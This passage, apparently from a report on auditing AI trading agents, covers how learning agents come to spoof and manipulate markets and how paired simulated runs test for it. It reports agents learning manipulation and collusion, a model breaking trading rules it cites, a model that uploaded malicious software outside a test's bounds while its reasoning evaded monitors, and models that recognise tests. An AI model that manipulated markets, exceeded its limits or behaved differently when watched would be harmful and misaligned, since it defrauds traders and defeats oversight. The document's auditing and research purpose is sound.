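Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, observed this in a much more detailed simulation. The market contained 1,000 slower traders, who relied on their own valuations of the share, and ten fast traders, who predicted prices from the order book. Byrd did not encourage the learning agent to spoof. It received a reward when it closed a position and a small penalty for every request it sent to the exchange. It could buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the market, refresh that order, cancel it, sell or do nothing.

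Byrd trained the agent for ten simulated market days, had it trade for ten more, and repeated this ten times. The restricted version in the table could only buy at once, sell or do nothing. The last column shows the average output, from 0 to 1, of a neural network that Byrd had trained to recognise a hand-written spoofing program.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | 0.000 |
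| Unrestricted, orders of 750 shares | $23,644 | 0.755 on average across all order sizes |
| Unrestricted, orders of 1,500 shares | $120,997 | as above |
| Unrestricted, orders of 2,500 shares | $61,764 | as above |
| Unrestricted, with a penalty for resembling the spoofer | $19,987 | 0.072 |

The victims lost far more than the agent gained. With orders of 1,500 shares, the ten fast traders together lost about $5 million a day, most of it to slower traders who happened to be on the other side of their trades. An investigator who considered only the agent's profit would badly underestimate the damage.

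The gap between $405 and $120,997 overstates what spoofing contributed, because the restricted agent couldn't leave any orders waiting in the book, even honest ones. The penalised agent is a fairer comparison, but with it in the market the fast traders still lost roughly $786,000 a day, against about $14,000 with the restricted agent. The penalised agent may have found ways to mislead them that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd accepts that this kind of training can inhibit only behaviour the detector has learned to spot.

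Byrd had already checked that a fixed program could spoof at a profit using the same list of actions, so the learning agent only had to put those actions in a profitable order. It did so in ten days of simulated trading.

### A period that contains both legs

A nominal objective can be short and still cover the whole of a scheme as quick as Coscia's. If a firm scores an agent on its profit over five minutes and counts every trade in that period equally, a loss of 1 followed by a gain of 3 is a profit of 2, so the scheme can raise the agent's score even if the objective gives no weight to the distant future.

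An agent trained on short episodes can also learn to pursue profits that come after them. Programmers often divide a trading day this way for training. When an episode ends only because time has run out, they commonly add to its last reward an estimate of what the agent's final situation is worth, discounted by one step. That estimate includes profits from later episodes. The agent's choices could therefore take account of the market close even if its design document accurately lists five-minute episodes.

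The horizon does shorten if the program adds nothing at the cut and forces the agent to start the next episode with no holding. Profits beyond the five minutes then can't influence what the agent learns within the episode. The auditor needs the training code to tell whether the firm trained the agent this way.

### Marked value brings the profit forward

A firm can remove the agent's need to plan for a later profit by rewarding it as soon as the price moves. If the reward is the change in the marked value of its position, the agent gets credit for a higher price before it has sold anything.

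In the square-root example, the trader holds 0.75 units before the fourth purchase, when the market price is 101.50. The trader then buys 0.25 units at 101.65 per unit, and the price rises to 102.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked value of the holding | 0.75 × 101.50 = 76.125 | 1 × 102 = 102 | +25.8750 |
| Cash | | | −25.4125 |
| Reward | | | +0.4625 |

Most of the 0.4625 comes from the units the trader already held, which gain 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375. The new units add 0.0875, because the purchase pushed the price above what the trader paid. An agent that looks only one step ahead (*γ* = 0) would therefore prefer this purchase to doing nothing.

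The other purchases are also immediately rewarding, and that holds in the linear market too:

| Step | Reward, square root | Reward, linear |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 0.25 | +0.0875 | +0.0250 |
| Buy 0.25 | +0.2125 | +0.0875 |
| Buy 0.25 | +0.3375 | +0.1500 |
| Buy 0.25 | +0.4625 | +0.2125 |
| Sell 1 | −0.6000 | −0.6000 |
| Total | +0.5000 | −0.1250 |

No round trip makes money in the linear market when *κ* is 0.6. But an agent rewarded on marked value would still push the price up at every step, then lose money when it had to sell. An auditor can use the tests in the last section to check whether manipulation is profitable for the firm, but not whether the agent's reward encourages it.

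The agent would also have no incentive to sell, since the sale costs it 0.6. It would keep buying until it reached a position limit or a rule forced it out, as the rules did in the Tsaknaki simulation. Its order records might look like marking the close without a second leg.

Including options in the marked value makes the effect stronger. Suppose an agent's account contains the 10,000 calls, with a delta of 0.5, and buying 400 shares lifts the price by 0.05. The options immediately gain 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 250, while the agent overpays for the shares by at most 20. The agent can learn to make this trade from the rise in its reward when it buys, without any information about when the options expire or even what an option is.

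### Selection on longer results

Firms typically train many versions of an agent, compare their results and deploy the best one. The comparison usually covers a longer period than the training does.

Suppose a firm trains 20 versions of an agent, each with *γ* set to 0, and deploys the one with the highest profit over a month. Most of them learn to avoid any trade that loses money immediately. One has a habit, left over from training, of losing 1 in the early afternoon and gaining 3 later. It does this 20 times in the month and finishes 40 ahead, so the firm picks it. Its *γ* is still 0, so the agent gives no weight to the future, but the firm selected it for a habit that raises profit over the month.

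Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated the effect outside finance in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In their test, one action lowered the reward now but raised it at the next step. An agent trained only on immediate reward should have avoided that action. But when they trained a population of such agents and periodically replaced weak performers with copies of strong ones, some populations learned to take it.

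They also found that plain Q-learning with no weight on the future sometimes failed the test. Here is one way that could happen. Suppose overpaying for shares costs 1 today and adds 3 to tomorrow's result, and the agent keeps no record of what it did yesterday. If it chooses at random each day, buying days average 0.5 and other days average 1.5, so it learns not to buy. If it instead alternates between five days of buying and five days of not buying, the first buying day loses 1 and the next four gain 2 each, for an average of 1.4. The first day without buying gains 3 and the next four gain nothing, for an average of 0.6. The agent then learns to buy, because it credits today's purchase with the profit from yesterday's.

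*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports a related problem when two Q-learning agents play against each other. Their choices become correlated, which biases each agent's estimates of the value of its own actions, and the biased estimates then sustain the behaviour. The agents do not have to look ahead in either case.

Mizuta's *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (2020) relied on selection alone, using a genetic algorithm that generates many strategies, keeps the most profitable and combines or alters them to make the next generation. The strategies traded in an artificial market that responded to their orders, and the algorithm found that manipulation was the best strategy, although Mizuta had not asked for it. The market's response was essential, because an algorithm that tests strategies against a fixed file of past prices can't learn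 that their buying raises prices.

Retraining can change the horizon of an agent that is already trading. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained reinforcement learning traders on the same simulation platform that Byrd used, some with experience of price bubbles and some without. The traders without that experience followed short-term trends and made bubbles bigger, while those with it traded on what the asset was worth and tended to suppress bubbles. An auditor may therefore learn more from the data used for the last retraining than from the objective, which could have been the same throughout.

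### Memory and plans in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model often has no discount factor when it trades. It reads its instructions, its notes and its tools' output, then decides what to do. Its effective horizon depends on that text and on what the model learned in training.

Suppose the owner of the 10,000 calls runs such an agent every five minutes with the instruction to maximise profit over the next five. At 3.40 p.m. it buys shares, sees the price rise and writes in its notes that buying this share moves the price. At 3.45 it looks up the account and notes that the calls settle at the close. At 3.55 its task still covers only five minutes, but it reads both notes and now has enough information to connect the purchases to the options. If it interprets "profit" as the value of the whole account, buying shares even serves the five-minute objective, because the close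 now falls within that period.

The model might not need its own notes, because descriptions of pump-and-dump schemes, option expiries and closing auctions are common in language models' training text. A reinforcement learning agent has to discover a scheme by trial and error, whereas a language model may have already learned how one works. It may also refuse to carry out the scheme because it has learned that the scheme is illegal.

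*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) examines market bubbles and how AI agents form expectations and trade in experimental asset markets. A trader who knowingly joins a bubble pays a price that seems too high because they expect to sell for more later. Intertemporal manipulation requires the same kind of reasoning. But joining a bubble is legal, and a trader who expects others to push the price up isn't necessarily trying to push it up too.

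### Short-sighted agents that fit together

The two legs can also belong to different agents. Suppose a firm has one agent that buys shares for clients and must finish by the close, and another that trades options and is scored on its results over the next five minutes. The options agent learns that calls gain value shortly after the first agent starts buying, so it buys calls just before. Although the first agent isn't trying to raise the value of the options and the second never trades the shares, together they produce records much like the call holder's.

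At this point the firm may only have an agent that trades ahead of client orders, which is a different kind of abuse. The case comes closer to intertemporal manipulation if the firm notices that the desk does best on days when the share-buying agent is aggressive, and adjusts that agent accordingly. This selection connects the legs, even though neither agent has acquired a longer horizon.

The agents don't have to belong to one firm. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may make the same mistakes. A market can absorb independent errors, because one trader's overbuying offsets another's overselling. If hundreds of retail agents misread the same price rise as a signal to buy, a small first leg could have a large effect.

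In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas modelled a market maker whose algorithm learns where to place limit orders, and derived conditions under which it will learn to manipulate the order book. Orders on one side make fills on the other side more likely, so the algorithm can use them to complete round trips or to get rid of an unwanted holding. Spoofing is the special case in which the market maker would prefer the manipulative orders not to fill.

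The more willing a market maker was to hold inventory, the more often its algorithm manipulated the order book. That willingness is set as a risk preference, which would not look suspicious in a design document. When two market makers both used learning algorithms, the algorithms could learn to coordinate their manipulation.

### Planning agents that build bubbles

Coordination is harder when a scheme takes many steps and each participant could profit by abandoning it early. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes work with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on whether learning agents can still coordinate under these conditions. Their simulated market contains a few informed speculators, trend-followers who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little capital to correct every mispricing. The speculators can profit by carrying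 out momentum ignition together and closing their positions once the trend-followers have joined in.

Two problems stand in the way. Suppose two speculators each hold 100 units of an asset worth 100, and its price has reached 110. If they sell together at an average of 105, each gains 500 over what the units are worth. If one sells first, it might average 108 and gain 800, while the other averages 102 and gains 200. Each wants to sell before the other, and if both foresee this, they may never start. Dou calls this time inconsistency. The second problem is weak punishment. If one speculator holds back at the beginning, no large bubble forms, and the others can do little to penalise it.

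Whether the agents overcame these problems depended on the learning method. An earlier paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), used ordinary Q-learning agents. Each maximised its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next situation, so the agents weren't short-sighted in the sense of having *γ* = 0. They learned to trade less aggressively against each other, which raised their profits, but they did not build bubbles.

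Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls that method "reactive" because the algorithm responds only to outcomes it has already experienced. The later paper added a planning component, which lets an agent anticipate how the market will develop and trade accordingly. When the asset's value rose, the planning agents bought together and drove the price well above that value, then sold until the price came back. They also did the reverse, with prices below value. The agents did not communicate, and the pattern emerged when trend-following was strong. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) called the result of the selling a "crash-like reversal".

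Price triggers kept the agents to the plan. In the earlier paper's version, if a speculator traded so aggressively that the price passed a threshold, the others then traded aggressively too, which removed everyone's extra profit. According to Dou, the planning agents used compounded rules of this type. Each agent could therefore react to a defection without knowing who had defected.

The comparison between the two methods matters more to an auditor than the bubble. Both kinds of agent sought trading profit and valued the future, but only one built a price path and exploited it. A firm that added a planning module to an existing agent might leave its nominal objective unchanged.

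Trading that looks patient can also come from poor learning. In the earlier paper, the price triggers appeared when there was little random trading. When there was a lot, the agents still traded cautiously because a few bad early experiences had taught them to avoid aggressive strategies. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) discusses similar research, in which simple Q-learning agents got stuck in cooperation because they had explored too little and their learning had slowed too early. An auditor who saw only the restrained trading might wrongly infer a long effective horizon.

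### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein argues that results from these experiments are more likely to hold outside the laboratory than results from experiments on people, because people, unlike trading algorithms, may behave differently when they know they are in a laboratory. This is reasonable, but it applies better to Q-learning than to language models, which can often infer from their instructions that they are in a test.

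The larger difficulty is that the simulated market may be unrealistic, even if the agent behaves naturally in it. Byrd's ten fast traders followed the order book by a fixed rule and kept losing money day after day. The bubbles in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market occur only with strong trend-following. Real traders who lose money this way tend to change their programs, complain to the exchange or go out of business. They don't always do so quickly (Coscia profited for ten weeks), but a simulation whose victims never adapt can't be used to estimate how long a scheme would last.

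Real agents also face deterrents that most of these simulations leave out, such as position limits, exchange surveillance and the chance of a fine. The penalties in the 2015 grid study suggest that such deterrents could matter a great deal. However, they affect a learning agent only if they enter its reward, so a fine that the firm pays three years later does not affect it.

How firms train their agents also matters. Agents in these simulations mostly learn by trading in a market that reacts to them. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* notes that many deployed market algorithms learn offline, from previously collected data, and suggests that this may make them less prone to collusion. Offline training could reduce manipulation even more, because recorded prices don't respond to the agent's trades. This effect would be smaller if the firm trained the agent in a simulator with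 price impact, or regularly retrained it on records of its own trades.

The simulations also don't show how common this behavior is. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) adds that it is "nearly impossible" to work out how AI traders influence each other from market data alone, because nobody can observe the same market without them.

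Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas came closest to real conditions by checking their model's requirements against Nasdaq order book data. They found that an algorithm would gain from learning to manipulate the book. This finding is evidence of an opportunity in a real market, but it doesn't identify any algorithm that took it.

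## Testing what the agent trades for

An auditor who has a copy of a trading agent can rerun a trading period without the agent's smaller orders to see whether the large ones still appear, and can repeat this kind of experiment as often as the budget allows. The tribunal in the Mizuho case could not do this for the traders' orders from the summer of 2016.

### Freezing the version

Before the first run, the auditor freezes the runnable copy of the deployed system, including its memory and tools. Freezing only the model would miss other parts of the system that can vary. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a live trading system that ran 3,505 user-funded agents on a single language model for 21 days. The users' settings, the prompt templates, the way the system presented market data and the route an order took to the market all varied.

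The agent's memory has to start from the same copy in every run, because the agent could learn from one run's notes what happens in the next. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. A single changed decision may therefore be due to chance, so the auditor needs many runs of each condition.

### A market that reacts to orders

Trading programs are usually evaluated with a backtest, which replays recorded prices. Recorded prices don't react to the agent's trades, so the auditor needs a simulated market that does. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, ran the genetic algorithm described in the last section with and without a price reaction, using the same random numbers every time. When trades moved prices, the best series bought early, waited while trend-followers pushed the price higher, and then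 sold. When trades didn't move prices, the best series mostly bought shares that were cheap relative to their underlying value. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, so the result shows that manipulation can emerge but doesn't measure how often.

The simulator also has to repeat the same chance events in both runs of a pair. If it takes all its random numbers from a single sequence and the agent sends one additional order in the second run, every later number may go to a different trader, and the two runs are no longer comparable. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating the random price changes and background orders before trading starts. *CrashGym* (2026), a simulated market in which language-model agents choose how to intervene in a crash, uses counter-based randomness, which calculates each random number from its own label so that an additional order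 doesn't change the others.

### One hundred paired runs

The earlier agent with a five-minute nominal objective often overpays for shares in the afternoon while its account holds call options that settle at the close. The auditor prepares 100 sets of random draws, runs the agent on each, and sees these afternoon purchases in 80 of the runs.

The auditor then replays the same orders with the market's response switched off, so other traders no longer react to them. For the third set of runs, the auditor restores the response, removes the options and lets the agent decide again. The table shows average profit over all 100 runs. The first leg's cost consists of fees and the bid-ask spread, which stay the same when the response is switched off.

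| Condition | Runs with early purchases | First leg | Options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response on | 80 | −4 | +9 | +5 |
| Response off, same orders | 80 | −4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Response on, options removed | 6 | −0.3 | None | −0.3 |

Switching off the response lowers the total by 8.5, from 5 to −3.5, so the agent's effect on prices accounts for more than its entire profit. The CFTC had no such estimate in the DRW case. However, the estimate is only as accurate as the simulated market. Like the earlier break-even calculation, it also doesn't show why the trader bought.

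Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose the total varies between runs with a standard deviation of 40, mostly because prices move at random. Comparing 100 runs with 100 unrelated ones would give 8.5 plus or minus about 11, too uncertain to be useful. When both runs in a pair use the same random draws, most of the random movement cancels out. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10, the estimate is 8.5 plus or minus 2.

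In the third row, the agent bought early in 80 runs with the options in its account and in only 6 without them, so in this market it made the first leg for the sake of the second. This does not prove that it wanted to move the price, because a hedger would also stop buying if its options disappeared. It also does not settle whether the agent's behaviour meets a legal definition of intent.

Removing the options also makes the account smaller, and the agent might buy fewer shares for that reason alone. The auditor can rule this out by replacing the options with cash of equal value.

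Even if the early purchases had continued in about 80 runs, the agent might still not be innocent. The last section described a firm that deployed one of 20 versions because of a habit that raised its monthly profit. Such an agent would keep buying without the options because it never used information about them. To test it, the auditor must repeat the training and selection without the options and see whether the habit still appears, which takes far more work than rerunning a finished agent. An agent built on a language model usually rereads its account before each decision, so changing the account is often enough, as long as its notes don't mention the options.

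### Changing the period

The auditor can measure the agent's effective horizon by moving the options' settlement further away and leaving the five-minute objective unchanged. Suppose the agent buys early in 84 runs when settlement is five minutes away, 80 when it is 20 minutes away, 71 when it is two hours away and 9 when it is the next day. Its effective horizon is then at least two hours.

The drop to 9 is harder to interpret. The price effect fades with time, so a distant settlement offers less profit, and even an agent that looks days ahead might decide that the purchases aren't worthwhile. To distinguish this from a short planning horizon, the auditor can enlarge the options position until the purchases would earn the same profit however far away settlement is. A rule that makes the agent sell everything at the end of the day could also produce the drop.

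The auditor should also do the reverse, leaving settlement 20 minutes away and rewriting the stated period as one minute or one day. If the purchases continue unchanged, the written objective has little effect on them. The change is easy to make with a language model, which receives its objective as text. A reinforcement learning agent learned its period during training, so the auditor would have to retrain it.

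### Legitimate strategies in the same test

An auditor can't interpret the 8.5 or the fall from 80 to 6 without knowing what honest strategies produce in the same simulator. The figures below are invented, like those above. The response effect is the profit with the market's response switched on minus the profit with it switched off.

| Strategy | Response effect | Total with response off | Runs with early purchases, before and after removing the options |
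|---|---|---|---|
| Agent under audit | +8.5 | −3.5 | 80, then 6 |
| Bank hedging calls it has sold | −3 | −1 | 90, then 4 |
| Patient market maker | +4 | +3 | 70, then 70 |
| Arbitrageur | +2 | +6 | 60, then 0 |

The bank stops buying when its options disappear, but the market's response to its purchases costs it money by raising what it owes. The market maker benefits from the response with or without options. The arbitrageur looks most like the audited agent, but its trades would still make money in a market that didn't react to them.

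Simulations give some support to the market maker's row. Nandi and colleagues calculated the response effect for several scripted traders, using a price response fitted to Microsoft shares. An honest market maker that updated its quotes every five minutes gained 10.7 units from the response, while a scripted pattern of displaying and cancelling orders, which their rules flagged every time, gained 5.9. Treating a positive response effect as proof of manipulation would therefore implicate the honest market maker more strongly than the flagged pattern.

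### Two language models in TradeGauntlet

Nandi and colleagues used the same simulator to test two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on ordinary tasks. In each of 1,680 twelve-minute sessions, the model had to either buy 40 lots (standard trading units) cheaply or act as a market maker. Every minute it received the order book, its own orders and fills, and the reasons for any rejections. Some sessions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct, and some had checks that could reject an order before it reached the book.

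Every conduct alert was a self-match, in which the agent's new order traded against one it already had in the book. Without checks, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions with no reminder and 2 of 30 with one. Haiku did it in 3 of 240. Self-matching can create a false appearance of activity, but these cases look more like carelessness about open orders than a scheme. The simulator has only one account and one instrument, so the sessions could not show whether either model would move a share price to benefit an options position.

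The checks eliminated self-matches by rejecting any order that would cause one, but they also made Sonnet a less effective market maker. The amount it both bought and sold fell by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. Of the 89 orders the checks rejected, 63 broke a limit on how many prices the agent could quote at, and only 16 would have caused self-matches. A check for self-matches alone would probably have removed the alerts while reducing the amount bought and sold by much less.

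The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without detectably reducing its trading. For Haiku, it reduced trading by 2.8 lots per session and had no detectable effect on the model's few alerts.

### When zero alerts are guaranteed

Nandi and colleagues also proved that a check can prevent an alert from ever triggering. One of their checks limits the agent's unfilled orders on each side to twice the quantity that other traders offer at the best price, but one of their alerts requires a group of orders totalling at least three times that quantity.

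Suppose other traders offer 10 lots. The check accepts the last order in the group only if it brings the total to no more than 20. After that, orders can fill or the agent can cancel them, but they can't grow, so the total never reaches 30. If the quantity on offer changes between orders, the alert uses the largest value, which only makes it harder to trigger. The same argument works whenever the check's multiple is lower than the alert's.

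So an auditor who runs an agent behind this check and sees no alerts of this type learns nothing about the agent from their absence. The auditor should count the orders the check rejected, or rerun the agent with the check switched off.

TradeGauntlet's fixed rules missed some harmful patterns. A detector trained on labelled sessions was stricter, but it flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker that replaced its quotes often. All the detectors together flagged 23. The trained detector flagged none of 400 sessions by other honest strategies, so nearly all its false alerts would fall on this one type of trader. Since manipulation is rare, most of its alerts on busy market makers would be false.

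### Checking the price response in ABIDES

TradeGauntlet calculates the market's reaction from a formula, so the profit from moving prices depends partly on the formula its designers chose. Nandi and colleagues checked their formula in ABIDES, a simulator where prices move only because other simulated traders, 1,116 of them in this test, react to what they see.

The first test compared a test agent's wealth with and without its displayed orders. Over 100 sets of random draws, the smallest detectable effect was 10 to 20 times the expected gain, so the second test measured the price instead. Once a minute, the agent displayed some orders, recorded the midpoint one, two and five seconds later, and then cancelled the orders. The comparison run used the same draws with no orders displayed.

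Orders near the best price moved the midpoint in the expected direction by about 9% of half the bid-ask gap after one second, and by about 50% of it after five seconds. For small displays, the one-second result roughly matched the formula. But displaying six times as much had no greater effect after one second, although the formula fitted to Microsoft shares predicted an effect more than three times as large. Orders further from the best price barely moved the midpoint in the first second, which is hard to reconcile with what Tao and colleagues found in Canadian shares.

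With this much disagreement about how prices react, an auditor should repeat the paired runs under several price-response formulas. A difference of 8.5 that appears under only one formula may come from the formula itself.

### Citing a rule and following it

When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design a manipulative strategy, it refused in all 240 rounds. The model evidently recognised manipulation when asked for it directly, but this doesn't show what it would do with a profit target and an account full of options.

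*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow trading rules while pursuing a goal. Each model received the rules, a portfolio and an objective, then submitted an order with an explanation. A program checked the order before executing it. In one session, a DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond the market's 10% daily limit. It wrote that its order complied with all the rules and tried to sell 900 shares at the forbidden price, but the program rejected the order.

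On average, the program rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. A fourth model had too few complete sessions for a comparable figure. Astra's average is low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and each of those counted as zero rejections. Some rejections depended on information that the models had not received, such as how many shares they had bought that day.

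Orders in ReguSim don't affect prices, so it can't test for manipulation. It tests much simpler rules, most of which are numerical limits. If a model can quote a limit and break it in the same response, a firm shouldn't assume that telling it not to manipulate the market will work.

A trader's explanation can also mislead whoever reviews the order. Luo and colleagues showed four models 256 recorded orders, half of which the program had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders when it saw only the rules, the portfolio and the order. It approved 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation, but only 2 when it was also told to check each claim against the portfolio. The other three models showed no clear effect. Reviewers, human or AI, could reasonably check the order before reading the explanation.

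### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, but an auditor may not be able to rely on it in the same way as the chats and private notes in earlier cases. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together. An explanation can be persuasive without doing either.

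An auditor can test an agent's stated reason for a trade by changing the factor the agent called decisive. *Position* (2026), a paper on consistency in language models, describes this method and cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues as an example. If a trading agent writes that it bought shares because their price had crossed a moving average, the auditor edits the price data to remove the crossing and runs the agent again. If the agent still buys, the crossing was not decisive.

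Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test. Their system samples 30 responses to a prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, then changes one thing in the prompt at a time and samples again. In one example, a model was asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and explained that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

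Tools that examine a model's internal activity did not replace these reruns. Karvonen and colleagues gave another model three such tools and asked it to predict which prompt changes would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a more serious mismatch between reasoning and behaviour. During a security test, a configuration error gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet, and the model uploaded a malicious software package. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first concluded that the model believed this, but later said the model's own statements did not justify such a strong claim.

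Anthropic restarted the model from a point just before it committed to the upload and strengthened the evidence that the systems were real. In about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model then wrote that the systems might be real. But it still took actions outside the test's boundaries in roughly 45% of runs, about the same as before. It abandoned that method only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet. Anthropic also found that its monitors for written reasoning would have missed the incident, because the model's account led them to treat the environment as simulated.

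An agent restarted partway through may simply continue what it had started, which weakens the test. Mythos 5 tended to do this. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A trading agent restarted after its first purchase might keep buying for the same reason, so the auditor should also restart it from before that purchase.

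Written reasoning is still useful. Anthropic said it trusted the models' reasoning and their answers to questions more than its reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. If a trading agent writes that buying now will lift the close and help the options, the auditor has a specific claim to test, and the firm would find the note difficult to explain away. A note that the shares looked cheap is weak evidence of innocence, since the agent might have bought them at any price.

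### Agents that recognise a test

All of these experiments assume that the agent behaves in a simulation as it would in a real market. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

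A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which questioned two models after their tests. When questioned, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the test 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An auditor who searched only the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

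Examining the model's internal activity doesn't yet solve this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that this activity differed between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use in all six models it examined. But the auditor needs to know whether the agent recognised a particular run as a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test. None of the three kinds of tool they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

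Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study, in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. But *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

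A trading agent that recognizes the test could bias the result in either direction. It might avoid manipulation because it expects somebody to review its orders, or manipulate freely because nobody loses money in a simulation.

Paired runs offer some protection, since an agent that recognises the simulation equally often in both conditions may still behave differently in them. This fails if the change between conditions makes the test more obvious. Suppose the auditor lets the agent choose its orders again with the market's response switched off. A large order that doesn't move the price might look so artificial that the agent suspects a test and starts behaving well. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the agent stopped manipulating the market because it no longer had a price effect to exploit.

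The auditor can measure some of this by telling the agent in half the runs that the market is simulated and in the other half that it is real. If the early purchases occur in 80 of 100 runs under one description and 30 of 100 under the other, neither figure reliably predicts what the agent would do in live trading. Neutral account names also help, because models can pick up clues from names. In ReguSim, four models' F1 scores for detecting manipulation fell by 8 to 18 points when names that hinted at a trader's role were replaced.

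A reinforcement learning agent may not recognise a test, but it can still behave differently if simulated prices don't resemble those it trained on. Nandi and colleagues found that real share prices were two to four times as volatile over a minute as the prices in their simulator. For either kind of agent, the auditor should compare the agent's simulated orders with its live records. If the agent cancels 60% of its orders in the simulator and 95% in the real market, the auditor has not yet tested how it behaves in live trading.

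## Deciding purpose and responsibility when software chose the trades

Suppose that in the auditor's paired runs, as in the last section, the agent bought shares early in 80 of 100 runs while its account held call options, and in only 6 after the auditor removed them. A tribunal that saw a human trader behave like this would probably infer a purpose and ask the trader to explain it. But nobody can ban or imprison a program, so the finding has legal consequences only if it helps show what a person or firm did wrong.

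### Intent as a counterfactual

Some researchers have tried to define intent precisely enough to calculate it. The best-known attempt is by Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Their definition needs to know what the agent believes about the effects of its actions, how much it values each result (its utility), and what else it could have done. The agent intends to affect an outcome *O* by taking action *a* if:

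expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with *O* held at the value *a* would have given it

The agent would have had no reason to prefer *a* if it could have had the same outcome without *a*. *O* must also include nothing unnecessary, so that irrelevant side effects don't count as intended.

The call holder from the earlier example bought 4,000 shares, lost 1,000 on them and gained 5,000 on the options, for a net profit of 4,000. Not buying would have earned nothing. But if the settlement price had been 100.50 whatever the holder did, not buying would have earned 5,000, which is more than the 4,000 from buying. The holder therefore bought the shares to affect the settlement price.

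A bank that has sold call options and buys shares as protection would still want the shares even if its purchases couldn't change the settlement price, because that price might turn out to be high. The definition therefore distinguishes the hedger from the manipulator, which the auditor's original experiment could not do.

The auditor can then do a further set of runs in which the options settle at the price recorded in the matching earlier run. Without revealing that price, the auditor tells the agent that its trades cannot change it. If the number of runs in which the agent buys early falls from 80 to 7, while a hedging program given the same information keeps buying, the agent was probably buying to move the price.

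This works only with an agent that adjusts to what it is told. A reinforcement learning agent would keep buying as it was trained to, and retraining it in the altered market would produce a different agent. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors developed a related definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) and used it to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour. Their approach also depends on how an agent would adapt if the outcome were guaranteed.

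Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) draws on criminal law to define three kinds of intent. An agent has direct intent if it acts to bring about a result it wants, and oblique intent if it foresees an unwanted side effect as almost certain. Ulterior intent means doing one thing with a further aim, as when a spoofer places an order it intends to cancel. Oblique intent would be too broad a test for manipulation, because it would cover a pension fund that buys 500,000 shares knowing the purchase will push the price up.

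### Where the formal finding falls short

Even a clear result under these definitions describes a tendency across simulated runs, whereas a court has to decide about particular trades. The result also shows that the agent aimed to move the price, but that aim was not enough to establish price manipulation in the DRW case.

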